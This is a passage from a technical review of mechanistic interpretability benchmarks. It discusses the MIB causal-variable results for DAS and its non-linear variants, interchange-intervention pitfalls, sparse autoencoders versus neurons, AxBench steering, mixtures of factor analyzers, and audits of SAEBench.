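Later work on the same Llama model gives some indirect support to the first explanation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to look for the two inputs and the whole sum at the last token. Just after the layer 18 MLP, a 16-dimensional subspace held the sum, with 96.6% accuracy on test pairs. Just before that MLP, the best accuracy for either input was about 64%.

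Llama represents the sum through periodic features, each of which works like a position on a circle. For example, a feature with a period of 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same position, so it gives the ones digit. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP that compute these features. Setting those neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting only the MLP's other neurons to zero reduced it to 86%.

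A model that adds this way may not need a separate carry variable. On the circle with period 100, it can combine 17 and 25 directly into 42 without first adding the ones digits. However, Feucht and colleagues did not include a carry variable in their hypothesised algorithm or test for one, so their results don't rule one out.

### Non-linear extensions of DAS

One team entered this track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition with two extensions of DAS. The "non-linear" version passes the features through a small neural network during training. The "orthogonal" version only applies tanh, which maps each value to between −1 and 1.

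According to Arad and colleagues, both versions raised the average for RAVEL's country variable on Llama from 58% to 70%, and for language from 63% to 72%. For continent, the average rose from 75% to 84% with the orthogonal version and 83% with the non-linear one. Gains on MCQA were smaller. For example, the non-linear version raised Llama's score for answer position from 77% to 81%. On the carry variable, the orthogonal version scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS, and the team did not submit the non-linear version. So these results don't support the idea that Llama represents the carry in a way that only a non-linear method can find, but they are also weak evidence against it.

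A more flexible method can also get a high score by learning the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map from hidden vectors to features, a network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof needs some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
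- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

If each input produces a different hidden vector, a flexible enough map can calculate any variable from that vector. After the swap, the map can produce a hidden vector that makes the rest of the network give the required output. The match is then perfect even if the network never used that variable.

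Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using a version of IOI and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, it matched even randomly initialised models with 100% accuracy, although these models could not do the task. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps, like those in DAS, followed the model's own accuracy more closely. But it was sometimes higher than the model's, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

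The non-linear maps worked on new prompts with familiar names but failed when the test names were all different from the training names. MIB's IOI data can be used to test for this failure because the private test set contains names that are not in the public training or test sets, but the competition team did not submit results for IOI.

It is unclear how far this objection applies to the team's methods. Arad and colleagues say that the non-linear version uses its extra network only during training. If the final features come from an ordinary rotation, the improvement may be due to better training, and the proof would not apply directly. The orthogonal version also did about as well with much less flexibility. But Arad and colleagues cite the proof and call for more controls to check that such methods isolate concepts the model has. One such control would be to train the same featurizer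 on a randomly initialised copy of the model. A high score there would mean that the featurizer had learned the variable rather than finding it in the model.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Linear DAS has also drawn criticism. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping a subspace can change a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which creates an "interpretability illusion". Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others disputed this argument in a 2024 reply.

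Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied a more general version of the problem. A swap combines part of one hidden vector with the rest of another, and the result may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. Suppose a model only produces two-entry vectors within a distance of 1 from the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.

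This weakens one reason for using counterfactual values in MIB, which is that the model would produce them on some input. That is true of a full hidden vector, but not necessarily of a mixture of two such vectors. Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, including a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, but they did not test MIB's tasks.

Many conclusions still hold after a shift if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. But Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand in which an intervention changed the output from class B to class A through a unit that is never active for natural examples of A. Interchange intervention accuracy can't detect this because it only measures whether the output is the expected one. They also showed that a shift can have no effect in one context and change the answer in another, so tests on a limited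 set of prompts may miss the effect.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a second term to the DAS training loss. It penalises the swapped vector for being far from the average of natural hidden vectors that already have the desired combination of values. With a small weight on this term, the swapped vectors became more natural and accuracy did not fall. In a simple artificial task, a variant of the method also worked better on classes it had not seen in training. They caution that smaller shifts do not guarantee that a swap avoids hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

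## Sparse autoencoders compared with neurons, and how researchers responded

In MIB, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored lower than neurons, averaged over layers, on all 16 combinations of model and variable that Mueller and colleagues compared. Neurons here are single entries of the hidden vector. Researchers had taken up SAEs largely because they thought single neurons were poor units of analysis, so many of them had expected the opposite.

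### What an SAE does

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on hidden vectors collected from a language model. Its encoder turns a hidden vector *h* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from those values:

*ĥ* = *W* *z* + *b*

Each column of *W* is the direction that belongs to one feature, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each active feature:

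loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero values in *z*)

A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse copy of *h*. Training uses no labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. They work out what a feature means afterwards, usually by having another language model describe the texts that activate it.

The case for SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model can represent more concepts than its hidden vector has entries, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, a model with a two-entry hidden vector could represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, and a value of −0.5 could mean either the second or the third. But if only one concept occurs at a time, an SAE with three features can give each concept its own.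 Swapping one concept while leaving the others alone should then work better with SAE features than with neurons.

### The scores

The table shows the accuracy of DBM, the learned mask, with each kind of feature, including principal components (PCA). Scores are percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | Neurons | SAE features | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
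| ARC Easy, answer position | Llama-3.1 | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 72 (83) |
| ARC Easy, answer token | Gemma-2 | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 78 (98) |
| MCQA, answer position | Gemma-2 | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 52 (81) |
| MCQA, answer token | Llama-3.1 | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 65 (99) |
| RAVEL, continent | Gemma-2 | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 63 (70) |
| RAVEL, country | Llama-3.1 | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 48 (54) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma-2 | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) |

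Averaged over layers, SAE features scored 1 to 14 points lower than neurons, and about 7 points lower overall. The gaps were 6 to 14 points on the two multiple-choice tasks but only 1 to 4 points on RAVEL. At the best layer, SAE features beat neurons by one point in three cases, all on Gemma (the continent, the language and the carry). The lead on the carry means little, because no method did better than chance there.

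Principal components didn't help much either. They averaged higher than neurons in only 2 of 18 cases, both for the answer position on ARC Easy.

Mueller and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that, "across the board", SAE features did worse than every method except swapping the full vector. They make an exception for MCQA because PCA did so badly there. SAE features averaged higher than PCA in 10 of the 16 cases, including all six on RAVEL, but were 8 to 17 points behind PCA on ARC Easy.

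### Limits of the comparison

One limit comes from how MIB swaps SAE features. An SAE never rebuilds a hidden vector perfectly, so there is always an error *e* = *h* − *ĥ*. MIB mixes the feature values of the two prompts according to the mask, decodes the mixture, and adds back the original prompt's error:

*h*(new) = *W* *z*(mixed) + *b* + *e*(original)

Without the error term, the model would be running on an imperfect copy even if the mask swapped nothing. But the term also means that whatever the SAE misses stays where it is. If the mask swaps every feature, the result is:

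*h*(new) = *h*(counterfactual) + *e*(original) − *e*(counterfactual)

A mask that swaps every neuron gives exactly *h*(counterfactual), so swapping the whole vector is always an option with a neuron mask but not with an SAE mask.

The scores fit this explanation. At the best layer, SAE features did worse than the full vector in 9 of the 16 cases, while neurons did worse in only two, by one point each. For Gemma's answer position on MCQA, the full vector scored 77%, neurons 84% and SAE features 65%. Some of the information about the position may have been in the error, although a badly trained mask could have the same effect. Losing information is a defect in an SAE, but a different defect from dividing the remaining information badly.

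The result also depends on the particular SAEs. Mueller and colleagues used two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, without exhaustive tuning. An SAE has many more features than the hidden vector has entries, so its mask must learn more values from the same examples. But too little data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SAE features trailed neurons by about 9 points on MCQA and by more than 11 on ARC Easy, which has about twenty times as many training prompts.

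The masks had no sparsity penalty either, so a mask that needed a thousand neurons would get the same score as one that reached the same accuracy with five SAE features. Researchers value SAEs mainly because they hope to describe a model's state with a few features that a person can understand, but MIB doesn't test whether the selected features are few or easy to understand.

Finally, researchers had already thought of every variable in MIB, and the mask learns from examples of what should happen when that variable changes. SAEs are also meant to reveal concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Mueller and colleagues allow for this by concluding that MIB challenges the usefulness of SAEs for *known* causal variables.

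### AxBench and the case for better feature selection

Mueller and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one about steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to influence what it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, it used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, drawn from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features. A method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

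A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of them gives 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, which averages the hidden vectors for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's hidden vectors. SAEs were also worse than this method at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The supervised methods had up to 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAEs relied on features that a language model had already described.

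Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this reliance on descriptions made SAEs look worse than they are. They instead matched features to concepts using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, labelled with the tags users had given them. A feature matched the tag "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They also required evidence that the feature affected the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

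On several forums, steering Gemma-2 9B with features chosen this way roughly matched AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead used 100 random features with their existing descriptions, they got results much like those of Wu and colleagues. So how features are chosen and labelled seems to matter a lot.

Prompting still did better, and the LoRA score came from different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain. But they call the technique a form of "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products.

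This is the most direct defence of SAEs against AxBench, but it doesn't apply to MIB. MIB's mask selects features by their effect on the model's answers rather than by their descriptions, so poor descriptions can't explain the low scores. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, who all worked on MIB, argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features.

The evidence from the two benchmarks is not fully independent. Atticus Geiger worked on both, and he was first author of the paper that introduced DAS.

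### Circuits made of neurons

Work on circuits has also challenged the belief that neurons are poor units, but it used a different kind of neuron. An MLP expands its input into a longer list of values, applies a non-linear function to each, and mixes the results into an output vector. Arora and colleagues call the values just before this mixing "neurons". In MIB's causal variable track, neurons are entries of the residual stream, the running sum to which each MLP and attention layer adds its output.

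They compared the two kinds of neuron with Llama Scope SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B. For example, the model should follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits for each of four sentence types, and 40 pairs to test them. A good circuit had to preserve the model's preference for the right verb when they replaced everything outside it with average values, and replacing the circuit itself had to remove that preference.

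With integrated gradients, circuits made of the values inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output entries, but still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. Relevance patching (RelP) closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for a nearly perfect score on both tests. Arora and colleagues think the values inside the MLP work better than the output entries because the non-linear function acts on each inside value separately, which encourages the model to give each its own role.

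This result supports using neurons instead of SAEs, but not the kind of neurons MIB tested. MLP outputs, which count as neurons under MIB's definition, needed far larger circuits than SAE features did. If the same holds for MIB's variables, describing a concept could still take fewer SAE features than MIB neurons, even though the SAE features isolate it less accurately. The circuit test was also more favorable to SAEs in one respect, because it allowed a circuit to include the SAE's error as a separate component.

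Neurons also have practical advantages. They are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error, and researchers don't have to train anything new to study them. Researchers would need to retrain SAEs to follow a language model during its training.

### An unsupervised method that beat neurons

The failure of SAEs and PCA might suggest that unsupervised features can't beat neurons on MIB. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, found otherwise with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). An SAE describes every hidden vector with the same set of directions. MFA divides the hidden vectors into regions and gives each region its own centre and its own few directions:

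*h* ≈ *μ* + *W* *z*

Here *μ* is the centre of the region, the columns of *W* are its directions, and *z* measures how far the vector lies along each. One region in Llama-3.1 is centred on the word "National", with one direction related to sports leagues and another to committees and congresses. Shafran and colleagues trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on 100 million unlabelled hidden vectors.

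They then used DBM to select from the centres and directions, as MIB does with SAE features. The table gives their accuracy figures for RAVEL and the answer position in MCQA.

| Variable | Model | SAE | PCA | MFA | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | Gemma-2 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
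| MCQA position | Gemma-2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Language | Llama-3.1 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| MCQA position | Llama-3.1 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat SAE features in all eight cases, by 4 to 15 points, and beat neurons in five. It beat DAS only on the continent variable, by 1.5 points on Gemma and 0.5 on Llama, and trailed it by 12 and 21 points on MCQA. The paper's abstract calls MFA "competitive with" supervised methods for finding variables, while its evaluation section says MFA surpasses them. The table supports the abstract's wording for RAVEL but not for MCQA.

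Even the small leads are uncertain, because the scores come from different data. Shafran and colleagues report MFA's accuracy on MIB's validation set and say they took the other scores from MIB. But some of those scores differ from MIB's published best-layer figures by up to 3 points. For example, MIB's published figure for DAS for the continent on Llama is 83%, which would put DAS ahead of MFA.

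The comparison with SAEs is more reliable, since most of those gaps are much larger. It suggests that the problem in MIB was with SAEs, or at least these SAEs, rather than with unsupervised features in general. In a further test on Gemma, MFA had only the centres to choose from. It still scored 86% on the continent, but its accuracy on MCQA fell from 80% to 39%. The region of a hidden vector was therefore enough to identify a city's continent, but not the position of an answer.

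Shafran and colleagues also assessed readability, which MIB does not measure. Weighted by the size of their contributions, 96% of MFA's parts were interpretable in context, compared with 29% for SAE features. However, people judged MFA's directions by comparing neighbouring examples, while a language model judged the SAE features from existing descriptions, so poor descriptions could have lowered the SAE score. Geiger co-authored this paper too.

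### How researchers responded

Most of the recorded responses to MIB are papers that use it. Four teams entered the BlackboxNLP competition with ten methods across both tracks, which Arad and colleagues call a relatively small number. None of the teams entered an SAE.

Other researchers, including Jørgensen and Hansen, have questioned SAEs or the tests for them without discussing MIB. Chanin (2026) does so in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench. Chanin lists several negative results for SAEs, including a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving SAE research a lower priority. He sees SAEs' poor results against supervised methods as a reason to build better SAEs, which requires benchmarks that can show which SAEs are better.

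To test SAEBench, Chanin created artificial data from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on it. He also built a perfect SAE by giving it the true features. One SAEBench score, spurious correlation removal, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features linked to an irrelevant attribute. This score ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another score, targeted probe perturbation, often fell as an SAE received more training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

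Researchers cannot check MIB's main SAE comparison against the true features of Llama or Gemma, because nobody knows what they are. The true features of an artificial model are known, but such a model may not resemble a real one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark is a claim about what a field should consider important. MIB's claim is that good features are those that let a researcher change one concept and nothing else.

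Chanin's audit also gives a rough idea of how much chance could affect MIB's scores, which have no error estimates. He ran SAEBench's version of RAVEL five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. To be reliable, a difference between two single runs had to be at least 0.4 percentage points on the score for how well features separate attributes, and 7.5 points on the score for only whether a swap changes the answer. MIB's gaps of 1 to 4 points on RAVEL fall between these two thresholds. Its gaps of 9 to 14 points on ARC Easy exceed both, although Chanin did not test that task.
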